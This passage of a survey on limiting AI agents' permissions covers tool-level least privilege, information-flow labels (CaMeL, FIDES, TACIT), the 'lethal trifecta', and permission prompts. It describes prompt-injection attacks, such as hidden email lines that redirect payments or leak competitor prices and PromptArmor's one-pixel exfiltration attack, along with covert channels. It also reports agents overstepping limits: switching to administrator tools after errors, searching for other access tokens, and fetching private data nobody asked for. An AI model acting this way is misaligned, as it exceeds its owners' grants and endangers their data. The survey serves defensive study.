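PRISM's experiments show which tools a task can do without, but not which arguments are safe. For example, they would correctly show that paying invoices requires `send_money`, but would not limit who receives the money. Luo and colleagues report that most of the remaining failures were in tasks that needed permission to change something. They also warn that a sandbox returns a narrower range of results than real services, so a tool that seems unnecessary in testing might be needed in use.

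### Which results can be compared

These AgentDojo results look as if they could be ranked, but the rates without any defence show why they can't:

| Tested by | System | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidik and Rokach | AgentWarden | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| Luo and colleagues | PRISM | 58.2% | 6.1% |
| Luo and colleagues | Progent, hand-written rules | 58.2% | 20.5% |
| Shi and colleagues | Progent, current version | 39.9% | 1.0% |
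| Li and colleagues | ToolFence, with Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0.0% |

The rate without defenses ranges from 21.2% to 90.3% on nominally the same benchmark because the teams used different models, attack wordings and sets of cases. Luo and colleagues also counted any high-risk action, whether or not the attacker achieved their goal.

Only the two results from Luo and colleagues come from tests with the same models and attacks. In those tests, PRISM did better than hand-written Progent rules, but Luo and colleagues wrote those rules themselves, using one template for each class of task. The current Progent adapts its rules to each request, so their result is weak evidence of how well it performs.

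Li and colleagues also made a fair comparison by testing several defences on the same model, Qwen3-max. Tool Filter, which restricts only which tools an agent can use, reduced attack success to 1.5%, close to ToolFence's zero. But when there were no attacks, the agent completed only 48.3% of tasks with Tool Filter, against 64.3% with ToolFence. Tool Filter also stopped fewer of the attacks that change a tool call's arguments.

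Even an attack success rate of zero on a benchmark is weak evidence that a defense would stop a determined attacker. *AgentDojo* describes its original attacks as relatively simple. On AgentLAB, a benchmark whose attackers refine their text in advance and spread it over several records, 29.4% of attacks still succeeded against ToolFence with Qwen3-max, down from 76.3% without protection.

### Ambiguous requests and faulty rules

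A short request leaves out details that determine how much authority the task needs. A rule-writer can't tell from "Pay what we owe" whether to include invoice 418, which the company disputes. All 20 tasks in the Conseca trial required this kind of judgement, such as deciding which files are "important". A rule-writer that guesses wrong will grant too much authority or too little.

The rule can also fail to match its own explanation. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's example, the stated reason is that the sender must be Alice, but the rule accepts any sender whose name contains "alice", so "malice" would pass. This mistake does little harm in a rule for senders, but in a rule for recipients it could let mail out of the company, because a search for "@work.com" also matches "bob@work.com.example.net". Conseca relies on experts to check that each rule fits its reason, and they would have to read the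 patterns closely.

Keeping outside text from the rule-writer is enough only if the user's request contains nothing from an attacker. But people paste text from elsewhere into their requests, so Zhu and colleagues trust the user's intention but not every word of the prompt. The five calls that got past ToolFence all came from one AgentDojo task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". ToolFence correctly confirmed that the account number came from the user. Stopping the payment would have required checking the account against another source, such as the tenancy agreement.

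### Plans that change midway

An agent often discovers what access it needs only after it has started a task. It may open an invoice and find that the amount due depends on a credit note in a folder nobody mentioned. Granting access to every folder in advance would give the agent more authority than it needs, but if its permissions couldn't change after it started, it couldn't pay the invoice.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes giving an agent a small baseline of permissions that it can temporarily expand, up to a limit set by its owner. Each expansion expires automatically and draws on a budget that refills over time. A separate ceiling forbids certain combinations, regardless of the budget. In the main example, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something.

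The price depends on how powerful the borrowed permissions are and how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

$$\text{cost per minute} = \frac{1}{1-\phi} \sum_g h_g\, w_g$$

Here $w_g$ is the power of permission $g$, for instance 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor $h_g$ starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The fraction $\phi$ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has. The formula gives 1.5 times the base value when the session has one of the three elements and three times the base value when it has two, and the ceiling blocks the third.

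Suppose a coding agent that can read public bug reports has to repair a failing program. The software charges the agent 1.5 units a minute for read access to the code and 12 for read and write access. If the agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then borrows read and write access for another six, it spends 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. If it borrowed read and write access for twenty minutes at the start, it would spend 240. The software shows the agent these rates so that the agent can compare plans before choosing one.

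In a second example, a bug report contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private code repositories before its budget runs out. The ceiling blocks publication even after that access expires, because the code may still be in the model's context.

These figures come from a short simulation whose parameters Parkinson and colleagues chose for illustration, and nobody has yet shown that agents would respond to the prices. The budget also limits how long an agent has access, but an agent can copy a secret in seconds. An attacker could use up the budget to stop legitimate work.

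The invoice agent would exceed the ceiling because it combines all three forbidden elements. It reads mail from strangers, looks up confidential orders and makes a payment. Parkinson and colleagues would either have the owner approve an exception for each use or have a trusted program pass checked information to a separate session. The bookkeeping software that creates `pay_417` from the company's own records could be part of this handover.

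Researchers and developers now broadly agree that permissions should follow the task in some way. An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The wider report had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Under one of these principles, least privilege, an agent should have the minimum access for its current task, this access should change as the task does, and any increase should need explicit authorisation. Developers should tie permissions to the task, and the organisations that use an agent should decide which actions need fresh approval. The principle doesn't specify how to calculate the minimum access, and the systems above differ and make their errors in that calculation.

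### Harm within the granted authority

An agent with exactly the permissions its task requires can still do harm. An agent that must delete duplicate files can delete the wrong copy, and one that must answer suppliers can promise a price the company never agreed to. Removing the permission would prevent the harm, but it would also prevent the agent from doing its task.

An attacker can exploit the actions that the permissions still allow. In AgentLAB's longer attacks, false entries in several records can make a harmful action look like a normal step in the job. Li and colleagues found that such entries sometimes led ToolFence's reviewing model to approve overly broad permissions. Even without such a mistake, checking that an action fits the rules doesn't show that the records behind it are true.

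An agent can cause harm without making a forbidden tool call. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* notes that Progent does not address attacks on an agent's written output. Suppose the invoice agent has no payment tool and only reports which bills are ready to pay. A hidden line in an email could lead it to report that the damaged goods for invoice 418 have been replaced. The director might then pay the bill, even though the agent stayed within its permissions.

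Permitted calls can also do damage in combination. An agent preparing a reply to a supplier may need to read the company's price agreements and send an email to that supplier. Both calls are permitted, but the email could contain the prices that a competitor pays. A rule that checks only the tool and the recipient would allow the email, because whether it is safe depends on where its contents came from. Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES track this.

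## Stopping permitted actions from combining into a leak

Suppose supplier 88 announces that its prices will rise by 8%. The director asks the invoice agent to compare the new prices with what other suppliers charge and to send an answer. For this task, the agent may read every file in the contracts folder and email any supplier in the company's records.

Supplier 88's message contains a hidden line asking for the price list from supplier 41's contract. The agent opens that contract and copies the list into its reply to supplier 88. Its rules allow both actions, but together they give supplier 88 a competitor's prices.

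Such leaks can happen without an attacker. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to start a software project by copying a configuration file from an older one, then to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, which the agent publishes with everything else. The researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku. Cutting off the agent's network access would have prevented the leak, but the researchers expect users to turn off such a restriction quickly because they need to publish things.

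A sandbox that restricts an agent to listed files and network addresses won't prevent the leak either if the contract and the mail server are both on the list. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an attacker who can get an agent to send email only has to make it write a plausible email.

### The confinement problem

Lampson, who introduced the access matrix, named this difficulty the confinement problem in 1973. A customer gives private data to a service program that somebody else wrote, and wants to be sure the program can't pass the data on. Taking away its access to files and other programs closes the obvious routes. But Lampson pointed out that the program could still encode data in the bill the service sends. It could also vary the machine's speed in a pattern that another program can time. Lampson used the term "covert channel" for routes like this second one, which were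 never meant to carry information.

KeyKOS could confine a program by giving it no references that led outside. That would suit the small program that converts the invoice agent's attachments into text, because that program has no reason to contact anyone. The agent has to write to suppliers, so the enforcement point must let some information out and block the rest. To do that, it needs a record of where the contents of each outgoing email came from.

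### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data. Anything computed from the data inherits the label, and the enforcement point compares the label with the destination before any data leaves. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of label, both from research in the 1970s. Confidentiality labels, which follow a model by Bell and LaPadula, record how secret the data is. Integrity labels, which follow a model by Biba, record how much it can be trusted.

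A confidentiality label can simply list the people who may read something. If a text draws on two documents $x$ and $y$, only people who may read both documents may read the text:

$$\text{readers}(x, y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

Contract 88 might have the readers {finance staff, supplier 88}, and contract 41 the readers {finance staff, supplier 41}. A reply that draws on both then has only finance staff as its readers, so the enforcement point refuses to email it to supplier 88, no matter how the agent has reworded the prices.

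Integrity works the other way round. Combining trusted and untrusted data gives an untrusted result, because whoever wrote the untrusted part may have influenced the whole.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) turns these labels into two rules for tool calls. The first allows a consequential action only if it comes from trusted data. The second allows the agent to send information only if every recipient is authorised to read it. The second rule would stop the price list from leaking. It would not stop a payment to an attacker's account, because the payment reveals nothing secret, but the first rule would.

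Language models make labels hard to use. In ordinary code, software can track which inputs went into each result, but a model's output could depend on anything in its context, so the safe assumption is that it depends on everything there. Once the agent has read one stranger's email, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted. After reading contract 41, it can't send supplier 88 any message, even a simple refusal. Some researchers try to estimate which inputs influenced an answer and drop the labels from the rest. *APPA* (2026) treats this as a possible addition to its system, provided the estimate is sound.

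### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

A simpler approach is to avoid the dangerous combination. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against letting one agent combine access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may control, and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content that makes the agent collect the private data and send it to the attacker.

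Willison's page *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page that looked like a developer guide contained instructions in one-pixel type. These instructions led the model to collect passwords and code from the user's workspace and send them out by opening a malicious website in a browser.

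Meta published a similar rule, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025. In any session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Because the third property includes changing things, the rule covers payments as well as leaks.

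Parkinson and colleagues proposed a ceiling for borrowed permissions that blocks the same combination. The invoice agent has all three properties. The company could remove one by having the agent draft replies for an employee to send, or by having it work only from the director's typed questions and never open a supplier's email.

The rule is easy to apply because it requires no labels on individual files, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that emails a supplier "we received your invoice" from one that emails the price list. It also doesn't cover the published key in the example from Adam and colleagues, where the agent had read nothing untrusted.

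Software can apply the rule more selectively by tracking what has entered the agent's context. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests a "toxic flow" policy that lets an agent read any file but blocks outgoing email once both untrusted input and sensitive data have entered its context. The policy stopped the attack in all five trials, and the agent completed the harmless task in all five. The test covered only one scenario, however. Under this policy, the invoice agent would lose the ability to send email within minutes of starting work.

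### CaMeL and the two-model design

An agent can plan a task without reading untrusted text if a different model reads it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) traces this two-model design to a proposal by Willison in 2023. A planning model sees the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails and documents but has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into variables, which the planning model can refer to by name without seeing their contents.

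This protects the plan, but not the data that passes through it. If the planner asks for the sender's address, a hidden instruction can make the quarantined model return a different one. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds labels to the data to address this problem.

CaMeL's planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. Suppose the director asks the agent to send contract 88 to whoever requested it in the latest email. In simplified form, the plan might be:

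```python
email = read_mail(newest=True)
recipient = ask_quarantined("Who wants the contract?", email)
contract = read_files("contracts/88.pdf")
send_email(recipient, contract)
```

An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers. (CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities", but they describe data and are not references that permit the use of an object.) The label on `recipient` records that the value came from an email, and the label on `contract` lists the finance staff and supplier 88 as permitted readers.

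A hidden line in the email can't add a step to the plan, because the planner never reads the email. The line can still make the quarantined model put the attacker's address in `recipient`. Before running `send_email`, the interpreter checks that address against the contract's permitted readers and refuses the call because it isn't among them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives altered recipients and file names as typical attacks that CaMeL blocks this way.

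Odersky and colleagues reproduce CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat accounts. In 963 attack trials per model, no attack succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one succeeded with o4-mini-high. With o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed 62.5% to 81.4% of users' tasks, depending on the domain. With Gemini, it completed about half in three domains but only 1.4% in travel.

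Three rival teams have since tested CaMeL and found much lower task success:

- *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with its policies switched on, with each of two models. With the policies off, it did about as well as the rival system.
- *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.
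- *Kairos* (2026) reports, for one agent model, an average attack success rate of 0.4% with CaMeL and 28.3% with no defence. Under attack, CaMeL completed 37% of tasks, and the undefended agent 72%.

Each team was promoting its own system, and they used different models and setups, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the teams agree that CaMeL stops nearly every attack and fails to complete a large share of the tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* claims that CaMeL maintains "comparable task performance", which seems too generous.

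Better engineering may not recover all the lost tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* cites TypeGuard, another system with similar policies, which completed 15 of 21 team-chat tasks with the policies disabled and 8 with them enabled. TypeGuard's developers concluded that many of the tasks require sending information where no secure policy would allow it. The comparison for supplier 88 is such a task, because even an honest reply depends on other suppliers' contracts.

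### FIDES and the label on a conversation

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also uses labels and a quarantined model, but its planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. It keeps a label for everything in the planner's context. When a tool returns data that would make that label more restrictive, FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Trusted parts of the same result stay visible.

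Suppose the director asks the agent to post a summary of the day's supplier emails to the finance team's chat. The planner calls `read_mail` and gets variables in place of the messages. It uses the quarantined model to summarise them, gets the summary in another variable, and posts that variable's contents to the chat. The decision to post came only from the director's request, so FIDES can allow it even though the summary is untrusted.

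Sometimes the planner must know what a message contains before it can choose the next step. It can open the variable, but then its whole context becomes untrusted and FIDES may block later actions. Costa and colleagues therefore let the planner ask for an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no, or one item from a short list. A policy can accept such an answer even when its source is untrusted, because an attacker can't fit a new instruction into an answer that limited.

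The same method could let the agent answer supplier 88. The quarantined model would read all the contracts and report only whether the new prices are above those of the other suppliers. But even a single bit can be enough for an attacker, such as a false "yes" when the question is whether the replacement goods for invoice 418 have arrived. Twenty yes-or-no answers are also enough to find any price up to a million euros to the nearest euro, so a company that releases single bits has to count them, as it counts payments.

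Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent with no checks, 21 against FIDES with its policies off, and none against FIDES with them on. AgentDojo had counted three successes in that last case, but the researchers reviewed them and rejected all three as benign or misjudged. Across all the systems they tested, the cases they rejected included attacks that asked only for something the policy allowed, or that changed the text of an answer without triggering a forbidden action, so the zero means that no attack broke the policy.

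The ordinary agent also had no successful attacks once it had the same policy checks. The advantage of FIDES lies in how much work it can still do, as these results without attacks show:

| Domain | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
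| Team chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed 50% of tasks on average across the four domains, while the ordinary agent completed 42% with checks and 84% without them. FIDES did worse in travel, where the policy lets an agent use many tools after reading untrusted text. The checks therefore didn't reduce the number of travel tasks the ordinary agent completed, and GPT-4o's trouble with variables became the main obstacle. With OpenAI's o1, a better reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

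FIDES fails many of the banking tasks by design. Those tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is uncomfortably close to the invoice agent's job, and FIDES blocks the payment once the file's text has reached the planner.

The researchers also labelled the data in a way that made the security test easier than real use. They marked a type of field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear in the test. A company labelling its own data can't be sure of covering every such place.

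### TACIT and code that the compiler refuses

CaMeL and FIDES check labels while the agent is working, whereas TACIT, built by Odersky and colleagues, checks the agent's code before it runs. The agent writes its actions in Scala 3, a programming language whose compiler can track which capabilities code uses. These are capabilities in the original sense, unlike CaMeL's labels.

TACIT also trusts the agent less. It treats the model as a possible attacker, perhaps running on another company's computers, that must never see secret text at all. Secret files therefore reach the agent's code inside a wrapper called `Classified`:

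```scala
requestFileSystem("/contracts") {
  val contract = readClassified("/contracts/41.txt")
  val summary = chat(contract.map(text =>
    s"Summarise the delivery terms: $text"))
  println(summary)                     // agent sees Classified(****)

  contract.map(text => println(text))  // compiler error
}
```

The `map` method runs a function on the hidden text and wraps the result again. It accepts only functions that hold no capabilities. Adding an instruction to the front of the text requires no capability, so the compiler accepts the first use of `map`. The function in the last line prints the text, which requires a capability for output, so the compiler rejects the snippet and none of it runs. The compiler would also reject a function that wrote the contract to a file or sent it over the network.

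The `chat` call sends the wrapped text to a separate model that the company trusts, and wraps that model's answer. When the code prints the summary, the user sees it on a private channel, while the agent receives only `Classified(****)`. The agent can have a secret document summarised without reading the document or the summary.

The first line of the code limits access to files. `requestFileSystem` creates a capability for one folder, and that capability stops working when the block ends. The library refuses paths outside the folder while the code is running. The compiler makes sure that the agent can't keep a file open for later:

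```scala
val saved = requestFileSystem("/contracts") {
  access("/contracts/41.txt")  // compiler error: file escapes the block
}
```

These guarantees would fail if the agent could disguise a function that holds a capability as one that holds none. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode" that forbids the language features that would allow this. Researchers have proved the underlying type system sound, but Odersky and colleagues say a proof for safe mode is still to come.

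TACIT's published library has no function that sends classified text to an outsider, so the invoice agent couldn't use such text to answer supplier 88. The company's programmers would have to add a function that takes wrapped text and a recipient, and decides whether the recipient may have it. That function would need the same information about permitted readers that CaMeL and FIDES keep in their labels.

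### How well TACIT works

Odersky and colleagues built their own benchmark around a small software project with a folder of secrets, including passwords and internal documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 hidden instructions each, which makes 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user was the attacker. Five of these asked directly for secrets, and six used a false identity or pretext, such as an administrator dealing with an emergency. Each model went through all 131 trials twice, once with the wrapper and once with the secrets as plain text:

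| Share of trials without a leak | Wrapper | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% |

The percentages for plain text make the unprotected models look safer than they were. Sonnet resisted all 120 hidden instructions, and MiniMax all but three. But of the 11 malicious requests, two succeeded with Sonnet and eight with MiniMax. A benchmark with more malicious requests would have shown a much larger benefit from the wrapper. However, the researchers designed the benchmark around the kind of leak that TACIT prevents, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

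The wrapper didn't reduce the share of ordinary tasks that the models completed. Sonnet completed 99.2% with it and 83.3% without it, and MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's low score without the wrapper comes from their setup, because Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

Writing Scala instead of calling tools directly made little difference on other benchmarks. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better with Scala. In a test of repairing real software, MiniMax solved 41.7% of the problems with Scala and 43.3% without it. In the customer-service tests, the compiler rejected at most 8% of the code, and the models usually fixed it in one or two attempts.

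On AgentDojo, only one attack in 963 succeeded against TACIT with o4-mini-high, and none with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the successful attack, the agent booked the right hotel but then quoted the user a review containing a planted recommendation for another. TACIT's task success differs widely from CaMeL's published figures in places, though Odersky and colleagues call the two comparable. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of office tasks, compared with 81.4% for CaMeL. With Gemini, TACIT completed 64.3% of travel tasks, compared with 1.4% for CaMeL.

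*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same group's next system, which applies the compiler's check to agents that also write the code for running themselves, including calls to further agents. Each piece of code can use only what is available at the point in the program where the call occurs. In one example, a model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance and then returns the wrong type of result. The compiler rejects all of the code, so the balance stays at 100. An agent that ran its code line by line would have changed the balance before reaching the error.

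### What still gets through

Lampson's covert channels remain open in these systems. An agent that can't read a contract may still be able to learn whether its price is above €100 by running a calculation that takes longer if it is, and measuring the time. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that TACIT could leak one bit of information this way. Costa and colleagues likewise leave out timing and the size of network messages.

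FIDES also does not account for what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent reads a contract and emails supplier 88 only when the contract contains a certain clause, the email's arrival reveals that the clause is there, even if the email's text is harmless. Preventing this would mean blocking almost every action that outsiders can see once the agent has read something secret, which Costa and colleagues judged too restrictive. An attacker would need many such signals to reconstruct a price list, so this route is slower than copying the list into an email.

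External commands leave a wider gap because the Scala compiler can't check what another program does with the data it receives. A TACIT agent may have permission to start such a program, for example one that compares versions of a file. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only a few specific commands and running them in a sandbox.

None of the three systems can verify that a permitted result is correct. A hidden line in a supplier's email can make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, and the labels will still correctly mark that summary as coming from an untrusted email. A policy could block all untrusted data, but then the agent couldn't summarise email.

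These defenses all depend on labels and policies that somebody has to write. According to *SPA*, systems that keep detailed records of where data came from can express rules that simple labels can't, but their guarantees depend on a correct and complete policy for each tool. Adam and colleagues warn that descriptions of external tools are laborious to write by hand and hard to keep up to date. TACIT needs about 1,000 lines of shared library code, plus a few hundred for each new set of tools in the customer-service tests.

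For the invoice agent, somebody has to label contract 41 as readable only by the finance staff and supplier 41, and do the same kind of labelling for thousands of older files. If unlabelled files count as public, the agent can send supplier 88 any unlabelled contract. If they count as secret, it can't send a reply that draws on one until somebody labels it.

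## Asking for more authority during a task

An agent that starts with very few permissions will eventually get stuck. For example, an invoice may refer to a credit note in a folder the agent can't open, or the tool for looking up orders may be down for a minute. If the agent already has broader tools, the model decides when to use them. Otherwise it has to ask for more access, and a person or a program has to decide whether to grant it.

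### When a broader tool is within reach

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests which tools models pick when a narrow one would be enough. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 invented scenarios from eight fields, such as databases, education and healthcare. Each scenario offers three narrow tools and three broad ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each of the six tools could complete the task alone, so the agent never needs a broad one.

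In one scenario, the user wants to enrol a student in a biology course. The narrow tools include a request through the student's adviser and the registrar's normal registration form. One of the broad tools uses an administrator's rights to enrol the student without any checks. To test how agents handle setbacks, each narrow tool fails on its first call with a temporary error, such as an unreachable server, and works on the next. The broad tools always work. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, tried the adviser's route, got the error and immediately switched to the administrator's tool.

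Let $U_i$ be the set of tools that could do the job and that the agent has not yet ruled out at step $i$, and let $p(t)$ be the privilege level of tool $t$. The agent's choice $a_i$ is over-privileged if

$$\exists\, t \in U_i : \; p(t) < p(a_i)$$

which means that a narrower tool was still available. The main measure is the share of scenarios in which this happens within five turns. Yang and colleagues also counted how many narrow tools the agent tried before its first broad one, which separates agents that start with the broad tool from those that turn to it after an error.

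Six of the eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models were usually most likely to take administrator rights or skip a safety check, and least likely to act on more people or systems than the task involved.

Errors made even the careful models much more likely to use broad tools. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 of the 544 scenarios, but it switched to one after trying a single narrow tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated failures reduce a model's confidence in the narrow tools, though they didn't test that explanation.

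Agents have behaved similarly outside simulations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching settings files for other access tokens. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database got its token in a similar way.

### Instructions and training

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model not to use more authority than it needs. Yang and colleagues added a paragraph to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, asking it to prefer narrow tools, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same level before moving up. This reduced the use of elevated permissions, but the benefit shrank once the narrow tools had failed, which is when the instruction matters most. A more basic weakness, as Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents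 Like Operating Systems*, is that only the model interprets such guidance, so later text can override it.

General safety training didn't carry over to tool choice either. Yang and colleagues tried a published method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but that model's use of needlessly broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Enrolling a student is a harmless request, so training a model to refuse harmful ones doesn't teach it to be careful about which tools it uses.

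Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers showed the models about 2,000 worked examples, then let them practise. The models received a reward of 1 for finishing with narrow tools, 0.3 for using a broad tool after trying every narrow one, and −1 for using it sooner, with small adjustments for length. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests dropped by less than a percentage point.

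That result may overstate how well the method works. The practice scenarios used the same pattern as the test, in which a narrow tool fails once and then works, so a model could improve a good deal just by learning to retry. The scenarios also leave out tasks that require the broad tool, where an agent that refused to use it would fail. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation with six interchangeable tools and five turns leaves out much of what real agents face.

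Even after training, Qwen3-8B used a broad tool needlessly in more than a quarter of scenarios. This matters less if the agent holds no capability for such a tool, because it then has to retry or ask for more authority.

### Looking up more than the user asked for

Agents also widen their own access when nothing has gone wrong. *OverAct*, the benchmark that counts every step beyond what the user's words entail, covers private data in eight areas, including banking and healthcare. A user might ask a banking agent to "check my balance". One call is enough, but the agent may also fetch the transaction history, the savings account and the card details. The benchmark compares the set of tools the agent called with the smallest sufficient set:

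$$\text{scope inflation} = \frac{|A_{\text{actual}}|}{|A_{\text{minimal}}|}$$

All seven models tested averaged above 1 over 720 requests, from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for its successor, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3's low average overstates its restraint, because it also missed more of the tools it needed.

The wording of the request mattered most. Each request had a precise, a moderate and a vague version, all needing the same tools. Precise requests led to almost no extra calls, while vague ones led agents to call about 2.7 times as many tools as necessary. Reviewers of 340 extra calls judged 71.2% of them unwanted and 11.8% wanted. The unwanted share was lower for vague requests, at 63.9%, since the user may well have been about to ask for the rest.

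*OverAct* also compares several instructions that might restrain the agents. Listing exactly the tools the task required lowered scope inflation to 0.96 without reducing completeness. But when the list also included spare tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were. Agents are therefore likely to use permissions granted just in case.

When asked to justify each planned call, the models gave a reason for nearly every one and then went ahead, and the amount of private data they fetched needlessly rose by 9%. Telling them to strike out unnecessary calls cut that amount by 36%. When an agent requests more access, a fluent reason is therefore weak evidence to the approver that the task needs it.

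Coding agents behave the same way. *SNARE* (2026) reports that 19.51% of harmless coding tasks led to unrequested actions, across four products and five models. In one task, the user asks only to move an old database to a new format, but all four pairs of product and model in the example exposed the live system's passwords. The researchers generated these tasks to provoke such behaviour, so the percentage does not show how often it happens in everyday use.

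### How people answer permission requests

If the model can't be trusted to widen its own access, the system can ask the user instead. Phones and desktop computers have used permission prompts for years, with discouraging results.

In 2012, someone installing an Android app saw a list of the permissions it requested and could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and 42% of those in the laboratory didn't know the permissions existed. Only 3% of the online group answered all three questions about what specific permissions allowed. The questions were harder than they looked, and the researchers themselves discovered only later that any app could open the photo library without permission, which changed the right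 answer to their camera question.

Still, the screens had some effect. A fifth of the laboratory group could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of its permissions. Felt and colleagues thought these users might protect others by warning them in reviews.

One advantage of asking at the moment of use is that the user knows what the program is doing. Windows does this when a program needs administrator rights. But Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, in *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), drew on earlier studies to argue that such prompts train people to ignore them. Someone who has just started an installer wants it to run, so the question seems pointless, and after enough pointless questions people stop reading. The Windows prompt also grants an administrator's full power, even to a program that needs to change only one protected setting.

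Coding agents ask far more often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before every command and every file change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post reported 93%.

A careful reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of carelessness. Partway through a coding session, the researchers changed the text of one request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. The testers may have been less careful than people are with their own systems, because a mistake in the test environment wouldn't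 harm them. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these requests. Neither point explains why refusals became rarer as testers saw more requests.

By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Many of these rules covered any program in Python or a similar language, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Frequent questions can therefore lead users to give an agent more authority than a moderately generous grant would have given it.

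When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections surely concern the plan's quality rather than danger. But users have a reason to read a plan, and they are asked about it only once. A finance director would probably look harder at one list of the day's payments than at forty separate questions about reading files.

### When the choice is the grant

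Capability systems can avoid asking the user for permission. A user who wants to edit a letter already has to show the program which letter, usually by picking it from a list of files, and that choice provides all the information the system would get from a permission request.

On an ordinary desktop, picking a file gives a program no new access, because the program already has all the user's access. CapDesk, an experimental desktop from the early 2000s written in the capability language E, started programs with no access to the user's files. When a program needed a file, the desktop itself opened the file window, with the user's authority, and passed the program a reference to the file the user picked. The user picked a file as they would have anyway and saw no extra prompt.

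Polaris, from researchers at Hewlett-Packard, applied the idea to existing Windows XP programs that had not been written to use capabilities. It ran each program under a restricted account and gave that account access to a file when the user opened it. A virus in a spreadsheet could then damage that spreadsheet but not the rest of the user's documents.

Roesner and colleagues extended this from files to anything that belongs to the user, such as the camera, the location or the clipboard. Their mechanism, the access-control gadget, is a button that an app displays but doesn't control. A photo app, for example, reserves space on its screen for the camera gadget, and a trusted component of the system, the resource monitor, draws the button there. When the user presses it, the resource monitor lets that app take a picture. Depending on the gadget, the permission can last for one use, for a session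 or permanently.

A hostile app would try to trick the user into pressing the button, so the operating system has to protect it in several ways:

- The app can't change what the button looks like, beyond a few fixed options such as colour and size.
- The button works only when nothing covers any part of it.
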